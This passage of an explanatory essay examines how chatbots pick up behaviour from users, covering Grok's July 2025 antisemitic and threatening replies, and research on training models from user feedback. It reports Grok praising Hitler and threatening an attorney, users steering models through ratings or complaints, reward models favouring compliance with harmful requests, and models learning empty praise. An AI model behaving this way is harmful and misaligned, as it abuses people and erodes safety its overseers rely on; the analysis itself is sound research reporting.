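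Delayed feedback also involves some curation, because developers would still have to choose how long to wait and which outcomes to ask about. They would also have to decide whose ratings to trust, because an honest majority doesn't always outvote a dishonest user. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

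## Grok in July 2025: taking on the tone of a thread

Users can change how a chatbot behaves even when nobody trains it on what they write. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and insulted Jews in public replies on X (formerly Twitter). xAI says that the language model hadn't changed, and blames outdated instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On this account, a large model that had already had post-training picked up its tone from users' posts in its context.

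### Sixteen hours

Anyone on X can tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and Grok replies publicly. On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that two days later the company added a line to Grok's published system prompt instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

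xAI dates the fault to a later change. The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the company's statement, according to which an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. Staff noticed bad replies the next morning, and at about 3:13 p.m. they switched Grok off on X. The instructions had been live for just over 16 hours, about as long as Tay's first spell on the same platform.

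The best-known replies came after floods in Texas killed children at a Christian summer camp. A troll account with a Jewish surname called the dead children "future fascists". According to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Grok replied that people with such surnames keep turning up in extreme left-wing activism. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler". In the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of both houses of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

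Other replies threatened Will Stancil, an attorney who often posts about politics. He told Saeedy that in hundreds of tweets Grok talked about breaking into his house and assaulting him. In one, Grok used the times of his recent posts to estimate when he would be asleep.

xAI began deleting posts that day, after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, according to Reuters' *Musk’s AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025). It also said it had taken action to block hate speech before Grok posted it.

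### The instructions that xAI blamed

Grok's context for each reply contains its instructions and some or all of the thread, and the instructions affect how it responds to the thread. Suppose a driver posts about failing a test again, five strangers joke about the driver's nationality, and a sixth tags Grok. Instructions that describe a polite assistant make the jokes something to ignore or object to, while an instruction to match the thread's tone makes them examples to follow.

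The old set contained 11 instructions, and most of them were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI says it found the culprits through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three lines:

1. A line describing Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct.
2. "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
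3. A line telling Grok to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

The line about tone was an instruction to copy the thread. The line about giving offence removed a reason to hold back, and the line about being engaging encouraged Grok to please whoever had tagged it. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritise following earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly or refusing, and to reinforce any hate speech the thread already contained. Grok's own replies presumably made this worse, because each one became part of the thread and gave Grok another hostile example to match.

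None of the 11 instructions covered what to do if the tone was hateful. Most people told to fit in with a conversation would assume there are limits. xAI says Grok ignored its "core values" to be engaging, but doesn't explain how it had trained those values into the model. Post-training usually teaches a model to follow its developer's instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Here the two conflicted, and Grok often followed the instructions.

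xAI's explanation was more specific than the one OpenAI had given for the flattery in GPT-4o, because xAI named the lines and said it had tested them. But xAI published no results from the ablations, so readers can't check them.

### More than an echo

Copying the tone of a thread can't explain everything Grok wrote. As far as the published accounts show, the post about the floods was cruel about dead children but didn't attack Jews, and the question about a historical figure didn't mention Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references.

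The thread may have supplied the hostility, but Grok must often have got the antisemitic material from somewhere else, probably its training data. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories can be rampant. A few polite examples can bring out considerate behaviour that a base model has already learned, and a hostile thread can plausibly bring out abusive behaviour in the same way.

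Some of the thread's effect came back after the conversation ended. A week later xAI admitted that Grok 4, its new model, had been searching the web when users asked for its surname, because it didn't have one. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that these searches picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. In response, xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions. Clearing a conversation therefore does not always undo what a chatbot picked up in it, because a chatbot that can search may find its own past replies or other people's jokes about them.

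### What outsiders could check

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts since May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball. Outsiders could therefore see when the line about political incorrectness appeared, and that xAI removed it on the night of 8 July. They could also confirm that at least one of the old instructions really was old. The line telling Grok to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority matches one that xAI had published on 16 May.

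The New York Times tested Grok on 41 political questions, using the prompts xAI had published at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the prompt changes up to 11 July moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers. This is good independent evidence that a few sentences in a prompt can shift the model's behaviour without retraining. It is only indirect evidence about 8 July, because policy survey questions are very different from a thread full of abuse.

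Nobody outside xAI could inspect the faulty code or see how the old instructions combined with the published prompt. xAI deleted many of the replies, so outsiders can't compare each one with the thread it answered. The exact wording of the instruction about tone is also uncertain, because xAI quoted it in two different ways in its statement.

xAI says that before it releases changes to Grok on X, it tests the prompt against the range of personas found there. Either the update of 7 July bypassed those tests or the tests missed the problem, and the statement doesn't make clear which. The letter from Congress asked what testing xAI had done before its July changes, and whether it had seen any sign of antisemitism.

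European regulators have not settled the matter either. In September 2025, the European Commission sent X questions about the antisemitic replies, according to IT-Online. The following January it opened a formal investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), but this is mainly about sexualised images that Grok made of real people. Users had asked for those images, so that scandal concerns requests Grok should have refused rather than a tone it picked up from a thread. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still treated the investigation as unfinished.

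### Other possible causes

Many people blamed the published line about political incorrectness. Fortune (2025) had already linked the new prompt to a rightward tilt in Grok's answers. But xAI added the line two days before the worst replies, whereas the old instructions had been live for only hours. xAI also restored the line a week later, and The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt. The company evidently didn't think the line was dangerous by itself. It may still have contributed, because if both sets of instructions were in force, Grok was getting much the same encouragement twice.

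Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested that xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4 before its official launch on 9 July. Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* describes her theory as a "soft launch". If she was right, new weights might have caused the replies, and the case would be much weaker evidence about the effect of context. xAI said instead that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but outsiders can't tell which model wrote the replies. Grok attributed them to "an earlier model iteration", which is poor evidence because chatbots often have little information about how their developers run them.

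xAI's wider training choices may also have played a part. On 21 June Musk asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok, and the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. It is unclear whether xAI trained on any of this, or when. Bad training data would in any case be compatible with xAI's explanation. The instructions could explain why the abuse began that night, and the data could explain why Grok had so much antisemitic material to draw on.

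Musk put some of the blame on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant" and too eager to please. That explanation fits the replies about Stancil, which people had asked for, better than it fits the unprompted Nazi references. Hostile users no doubt made the episode much worse once they saw what Grok would say.

xAI's fixes don't show what triggered the behaviour either, because the company made several changes within days of the incident. It deleted the old instructions, removed the line about political incorrectness, said it was blocking hate speech and replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4. The old instructions are still the most likely trigger, because their timing fits best and Grok's behaviour roughly matched them.

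### Mirroring on ordinary days

Grok also copied users' tone when nothing had obviously gone wrong. For *@GrokSet* (2026), Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people read the flagged replies and found that users had seldom needed any technical trick to get them.

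Some users asked Grok to play a character. One wanted a statement about deadly rain in Nepal translated in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with added swearing, and Grok did so. In other cases Grok just adopted the user's language. One user asked why a dead animal's feet were moving in boiling water, then swore at Grok, which replied with a scientific explanation full of slang and swearing. Migliarini and colleagues argue that Grok treated a style as an instruction, even when the style conflicted with its safety training.

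Swearing while explaining muscle proteins is much less serious than praising Hitler, and the user may well have enjoyed it. The 0.09% figure is also too low to trust. The classifier flagged no threats or attacks on identity, even though the period includes 8 July. Migliarini and colleagues sampled fewer conversations in July and warn that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them. A reply can also recommend Hitler without using any word that a toxicity classifier would recognise.

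Even so, most of Grok's replies seem to have been inoffensive, although many of the conversations were arguments about wars, elections and vaccines. A post-trained model evidently doesn't copy the tone of every hostile thread it joins.

### A capable model that behaved badly

Grok 3 was far more capable than the models behind Tay and BlenderBot 3, and it had the relevant knowledge. At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, around the time xAI switched it off, the Grok account condemned Nazism and Hitler "unequivocally", so it could state the norm that it repeatedly broke that day. Larger models also tend to follow their context more closely, so Grok's skill at interpreting a thread may have made it better at joining in. This is evidence against the claim that capability alone produces acceptable behaviour.

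People who trust in scale can fairly object that Grok wasn't left to itself, because xAI had instructed it to match users' tone, and it mostly behaved better without that instruction. They could add that a more capable model would have understood that the instruction was never meant to cover praise for Hitler. That may be true, but such understanding helps only if the model also puts the developer's intent above the literal instruction, which depends on training as well as ability.

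The objection also limits what sceptics can conclude from the case. Grok had been through post-training and was following written instructions, so its behaviour doesn't show what a model trained only on interaction would do. Such a model might copy abuse more readily in a hostile thread, because it wouldn't have been trained to be polite. But it also wouldn't have been trained to follow instructions, and that training is why one badly chosen sentence affected Grok so much.

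## Learning from users' replies without labels, 2025 and 2026

Users often say so when a chatbot's reply disappoints them, for example by answering a joke with "not funny, I'm actually upset". Developers have mostly thrown such responses away. Since 2025, several research teams have trained language models on them without paying anyone to rate the conversations. Their results are the best recent evidence for the view that ordinary interaction can make a chatbot better.

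### What people write back

Most of this work uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort users' messages by type. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word" from someone who had asked for an essay. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were repeated requests with feedback, so people who continue past that point are mostly trying to get the chatbot to fix something.

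Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, found much less feedback in the same collection. They classed 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral. If we leave out the opening messages, the second attempts that Jin and colleagues counted make up 36% of follow-ups. The gap probably comes from different definitions, because Jin and colleagues included any retry that added a detail. One of their examples, "give me 20 more make them creative", may not be a complaint.

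### Rewriting a reply after a complaint

Jin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, and present it as a core part of the "era of experience" that Silver and Sutton proposed. When a user tries again and gives feedback, the model uses the feedback to rewrite its earlier reply. Training then makes the rewrite more likely and the earlier reply less likely. After the complaint about the bus joke, for instance, the model might produce "Sorry, that's rotten. Which part went wrong?", and would become more likely to give this as its first answer.

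The training step, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let r⁺ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rewrite is under the model than under the copy, and r⁻ the same for the original reply. The error is

log(1 + e^(−β(r⁺ − r⁻)))

where β controls how strongly the comparison counts. Take β as 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the error is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, the error falls to 0.22.

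The model also sees a short summary of what the user seems to like, which a language model wrote from the user's past conversations. A second version of the method uses this summary for requests that drew no feedback. The model drafts 64 replies, a reward model scores them using the summary, and the model is trained to favour the highest-scoring replies over the lowest-scoring ones.

Jin and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through post-training. They tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model compared each new reply with ChatGPT's original reply and judged which the user would prefer.

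| Version of Llama | Comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the user's feedback | 52.0% |
| The same, with a summary of the user's preferences in the prompt | 54.9% |

Ten participants each judged 50 replies and preferred the version of Llama trained on user-guided rewrites to the original 72.6% of the time.

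The second row of the table weakens the result as evidence about users. Having the model answer again without seeing the complaint produced about 70% of the gain between the first row and the third. Information about users made even less difference in the method that uses a reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with a set of reference answers, that method raised Llama's score from 20.9% to 77.9%. The same reward model raised it to 77.0% without any information about the users.

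Users' feedback still helped somewhat, although this experiment put it at a disadvantage. The researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies in the conversations with Llama's, so the users were complaining about replies that the model being trained hadn't written. Some of their complaints presumably didn't fit the new replies.

### Ten times the gain with a filter

The most important result for the dispute is that most of the improvement disappeared when Jin and colleagues removed a filter from their method. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from unclear requests. In the test based on WildChat users, the gain from training on user-guided rewrites was 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. (The 23.4 is a point higher than the improvement they report elsewhere for the same method.) On standard tests, the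 gains were 17.7 and 3.3 points, respectively.

They attribute the difference to noise in what users write, including poor requests, harmful feedback, and complaints that contradict the user's earlier requests. The filter relies on the reward model Athene-RM-8B, which Peng and colleagues list among models that developers typically train on large sets of human preferences. So most of the benefit came from a curated training signal, even though nobody had labelled these conversations.

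Even the 2.5 points came from selected interaction data. The researchers kept only English conversations from users who had between 3 and 100 of them, and used a language model to select users who gave meaningful feedback. In the instruction for rewriting, they also told the model to follow safety and ethical guidelines "even if the user suggests otherwise", a written principle that gives the developer's standard priority over the user's.

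People who trust in larger models can reply that the filter mostly checks quality. Much of it concerns the length of replies and the gap between their scores, and it contains no instruction to be kind. A more capable model might be able to do the filtering itself. This is plausible, since models can already label replies fairly well without human examples. But the experiment used only one model, with 8 billion weights, so it can't show whether larger models have less need for a filter.

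Training also worked better on a few exchanges from each of 1,268 people than on the same amount of data from 10 heavy users. This variety is an advantage of public conversation over a small team of paid raters, who may share the same habits.

In a further experiment, simulated users told the model where its mathematical solutions went wrong, for example "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without giving the right answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where the mistakes were because people had already checked the solutions step by step. Their feedback was therefore much more reliable than a stranger's complaint, so the result does not show that such light feedback from ordinary users would be enough.

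### A reward model made from complaints

Users' replies might also supply the reward model, if the filter needs one. Peng and colleagues tried this with WildReward. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to sort what users wrote after each ChatGPT reply into five levels of satisfaction. They then dropped the neutral reactions, which left 186,000 examples on a scale from 1, for outright rejection, to 4, for explicit satisfaction.

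The reward model learns to estimate the chances that a reply deserves a score above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reply's score is 1 plus the sum of those chances. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

This worked well on the whole. The version with 8 billion weights beat several much larger reward models on tests of factual accuracy, though it did worse on some others. Using it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the average score on six tests of mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and writing from 58.1 to 62.6. A developer could therefore use a language model to interpret what users had already written instead of paying for a large set of comparisons.

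But users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses them. Peng and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b look for such complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total. They then trained a smaller reward model, with 4 billion weights, both with and without the corrections. They tested each version on pairs of answers, checking which answer it scored higher.

| Training data | Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | Prefers a helpful answer when the request is ordinary |
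|---|---|---|
| With the correction | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the correction, the reward model favoured compliance with a sensitive request more than 70% of the time. A chatbot trained on its scores would probably learn to comply. The correction made the reward model worse at recognising when help was appropriate, but few developers would choose the uncorrected version.

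This result is unlikely to be random noise. People who ask for something harmful and get a refusal have a reason to object, while the people a helpful answer would have harmed aren't in the conversation. Most of the feedback in WildChat may therefore be sensible and still favour the wrong response to the requests where mistakes matter most. Collecting more conversations of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because they would contain the same complaints.

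The fix took little human work, which gives some support to the view that a chatbot can learn acceptable behaviour without supervision. A language model found the 572 problem examples without human labels, so nobody had to read all 186,000. But a person still had to notice the problem, decide that these users were wrong, and tell the model to overrule them. The model could do so only because it already had some idea of when a refusal is justified.

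### Rescoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used no reward model. They noticed that a language model can often correct itself after reading a complaint. Their method, self-distillation, uses this ability to identify which parts of the first reply were at fault.

The model first answers the user in the ordinary way. After the user writes back, the model goes over the same conversation again, this time with the user's next message added and an instruction to let it guide the answer. It doesn't write a new reply. It calculates how likely each token of its old reply would have been if it had known how the user would react. The signal for each token is

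A = log(probability in hindsight / original probability)

Suppose the model began the bus joke with "maybe", which had a probability of 0.6. The user answers, "not funny, I'm actually upset". With that message in view, the probability of "maybe" falls to 0.1, and

A = ln(0.1 / 0.6) ≈ −1.79

Because the number is negative, training will make "maybe" less likely the next time somebody reports a failed test. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the probability might have moved only from 0.6 to 0.58, giving a signal of −0.03, and training would change almost nothing. In illustrative exchanges from Kleine Buening and colleagues, signals are strong after relevant messages and near zero after unrelated ones.

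The method depends on what the model already understands, so it should work better as models improve. It also uses the objections already present in raw conversation, which the model interprets token by token without human help.

### Selected and unselected conversations

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback. This dataset is a subset of roughly 3% of WildChat, made up of conversations in which users express dissatisfaction or ask for corrections. The researchers then repeated the training with 14,000 random conversations from WildChat.

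| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Unselected conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The last column shows the closest case here to learning from raw interaction. The model was trained without a reward model, labelling or any selection of useful conversations, and it still improved slightly on three of the five tests. Its gain on AlpacaEval was about half the gain from selected conversations. Chance may explain some of these small differences, but training on such messy data clearly didn't make the model collapse.

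Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to copy the assistant's replies in the selected conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, while self-distillation on the same conversations raised it to 46.1. Users' responses were evidently more useful for training than the assistant replies they followed. Some of the copied replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

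Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why the method might give users what they want. They assume that a user is more likely to send a message the more it serves the user's wishes, and that the model revises its probabilities in the light of that message as an ideal reasoner would. On average, the signal for a whole reply then equals

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is how much the user values reply y in conversation x, and Z is a normalising term. The researchers call these assumptions idealised. Z also depends on the reply, so pushing the signal up is not quite the same as pushing r up. And the first assumption, which links what people write to what they want, is the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed no amount of behaviour can establish.

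Even if the theory held exactly, r would be specific to the person in the conversation. Suppose this person answers the bus joke with "haha, do a meaner one", and the probability of "maybe" rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The signal is now ln(0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.41, and training reinforces the joke. The calculation is the same whether the user is upset, amused or trying to corrupt the model.

### Preferences that reverse

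In another experiment, Qwen3-4B talked to a simulated user who liked short, casual answers suitable for a beginner. A judge preferred its replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The researchers also swapped the user's preferences for their opposites after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

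A chatbot that has picked up a bad habit could therefore lose it if users object, but it could lose a good habit as quickly if users stop caring about it or different users arrive. The experiment covered only style, so it doesn't show whether a model's refusals would be equally easy to reverse.

Another simulated user disliked filler praise such as "Good question", and the model learned to leave it out. Presumably a user who enjoyed such praise could have taught the model to include it.

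Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users might reward misleading or policy-violating replies and could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour over time. They write that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They suggest that a developer could add principles for interpreting feedback to the instruction that the model reads in hindsight. The model might then ignore a request for a meaner joke. This would be a sensible use of what the model has already learned, but it would also bring back a curated training signal. Filtering out suspicious users, as BlenderBot 3's researchers tried to do, would also add one.

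### Training while people use the model

The WildChat experiments used old conversations, so nothing the trained model wrote could affect what users said next. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model's output can affect what users say next. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer, while people keep using it.

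After each reply, a separate judge model uses the user's reaction to score the reply +1, −1 or 0. If the user has explained what should have happened, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge also writes a short hint based on the explanation. The system then compares the chatbot's probabilities with and without the hint, much as in self-distillation. In the main experiment, it updated the chatbot's weights after every 16 samples. This system gets smarter the more people chat with it, as Microsoft said Tay would.

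Wang and colleagues tested it on three simulated users who shared one model. A student wanted homework help that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. On average, the shared model needed about 10 sessions to satisfy each user from the first message, compared with 15 when each user had a separate model. Sharing also meant that one user's reactions changed the responses the others received.

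The student's request shows why satisfying the user is a poor test of acceptability. The system counted it as a success when homework no longer had the bold text and numbered lists that might give the AI away, but a teacher marking it might disagree. The teacher's own preference for friendliness was also easy to meet without doing the job well, because the test checked for phrases such as "well done!" A model can learn to add those to any comment, just as GPT-4o learned to please people who rated it.

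OpenAI has trained public chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Meta has trained them on heart reactions, both alongside other reward signals. Learning from written replies could avoid some of the problems with ratings. But old logs and simulated users can't show how real people would behave once they noticed that their replies were changing the model. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback if they know it has an effect. That seems likely, and it applies to adversarial users too.

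### Models that already behaved well

All of these methods started with models that developers had already tuned. Jin and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3 and two versions of the open model Olmo 3, one trained on demonstrations and the other on both demonstrations and preferences. These models could understand a complaint and respond to it helpfully before the experiments began.

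A base model might not benefit in the same way, because it might just continue the text when asked to use a future message as guidance. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the signal is weaker in smaller or less thoroughly tuned models, and the Olmo model trained only on demonstrations gained just 0.9 points on AlpacaEval. But Qwen3-4B gained more on that test than the larger Qwen3-8B.

The assistant in WildChat had also already been tuned. It was ChatGPT, which seldom insults anyone, so users rarely had an insult to object to. They mostly complained that essays were too short or ideas weren't creative enough. A model could learn a lot about being useful from these conversations, but very little about why it shouldn't mock a stranger.

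Neither team tested whether its models still behaved acceptably after training. The main benchmarks measure instruction following, general knowledge and whether a judge prefers the model's answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues added checks of truthfulness and common sense in an appendix, and found no real change. Neither team reported a test with abusive users or dangerous requests, so it's unclear whether learning from replies affected the models' safety.

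### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Such a test might have found something. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers, then measured how often the models went along with harmful requests. After training on 3,000 randomly chosen examples, the rate rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that Jin and colleagues started from, and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

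Longer training did more damage. The researchers fine-tuned models on four harmless subjects in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Llama complied with an average of 44% of harmful requests across the four stages, and Qwen2.5 with 37%. The rates varied a lot between stages, but both averages were far above the models' starting rates.

Bach and colleagues traced much of the damage to examples with large gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the model's weights. Many were questions with very short answers, whereas tuned models usually give long ones. Training on them seemed to move the models back towards their state before post-training. Users' complaints might have a similar effect when users demand a change of format. In one example from the self-distillation paper, a user writes, "I said YES or NO only."

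Stable scores on other tests don't show that a model still refuses harmful requests. Bach and colleagues compared several training methods on Qwen2.5. The resulting models scored within a point of each other on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but their compliance with harmful requests ranged from 10% to 37%. Kleine Buening and colleagues used HellaSwag, among other tests, to check that self-distillation had done no harm.

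The damage is partly avoidable. When Bach and colleagues trained only on the fifth of examples whose gradients were closest to the middle of the range, average compliance fell from 44% to 18% for Llama and from 37% to 10% for Qwen2.5. Nobody had to decide which examples showed good behaviour, so this selection isn't curation in the usual sense. But it protects only the behaviour that the models had already learned from curated training.

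These experiments trained models to copy fixed answers, which is different from learning from complaints. Self-distillation makes small changes to the model's own replies and may well disturb its safety training less, but somebody would have to measure this.

Small changes in how often a model refuses harmful requests are hard to measure. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice and asked it 35 harmful questions. The share it refused fell from 87.1% to 78.6%. This drop is about as large as the changes Bach and colleagues found after training on a single subject, but with only 35 questions it could be due to chance. Training on subtly harmful advice instead lowered the share to 62.3%.

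Kaplan also varied how much of the advice was harmful, and tested whether the model would decline chances to gain resources or influence that it didn't need. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model seemed unaffected as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, it declined these chances 30 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct advice. A company that retrained a chatbot on its users' replies could therefore test it with reasoning on, find nothing wrong, and discover the change only after turning reasoning off to save money.
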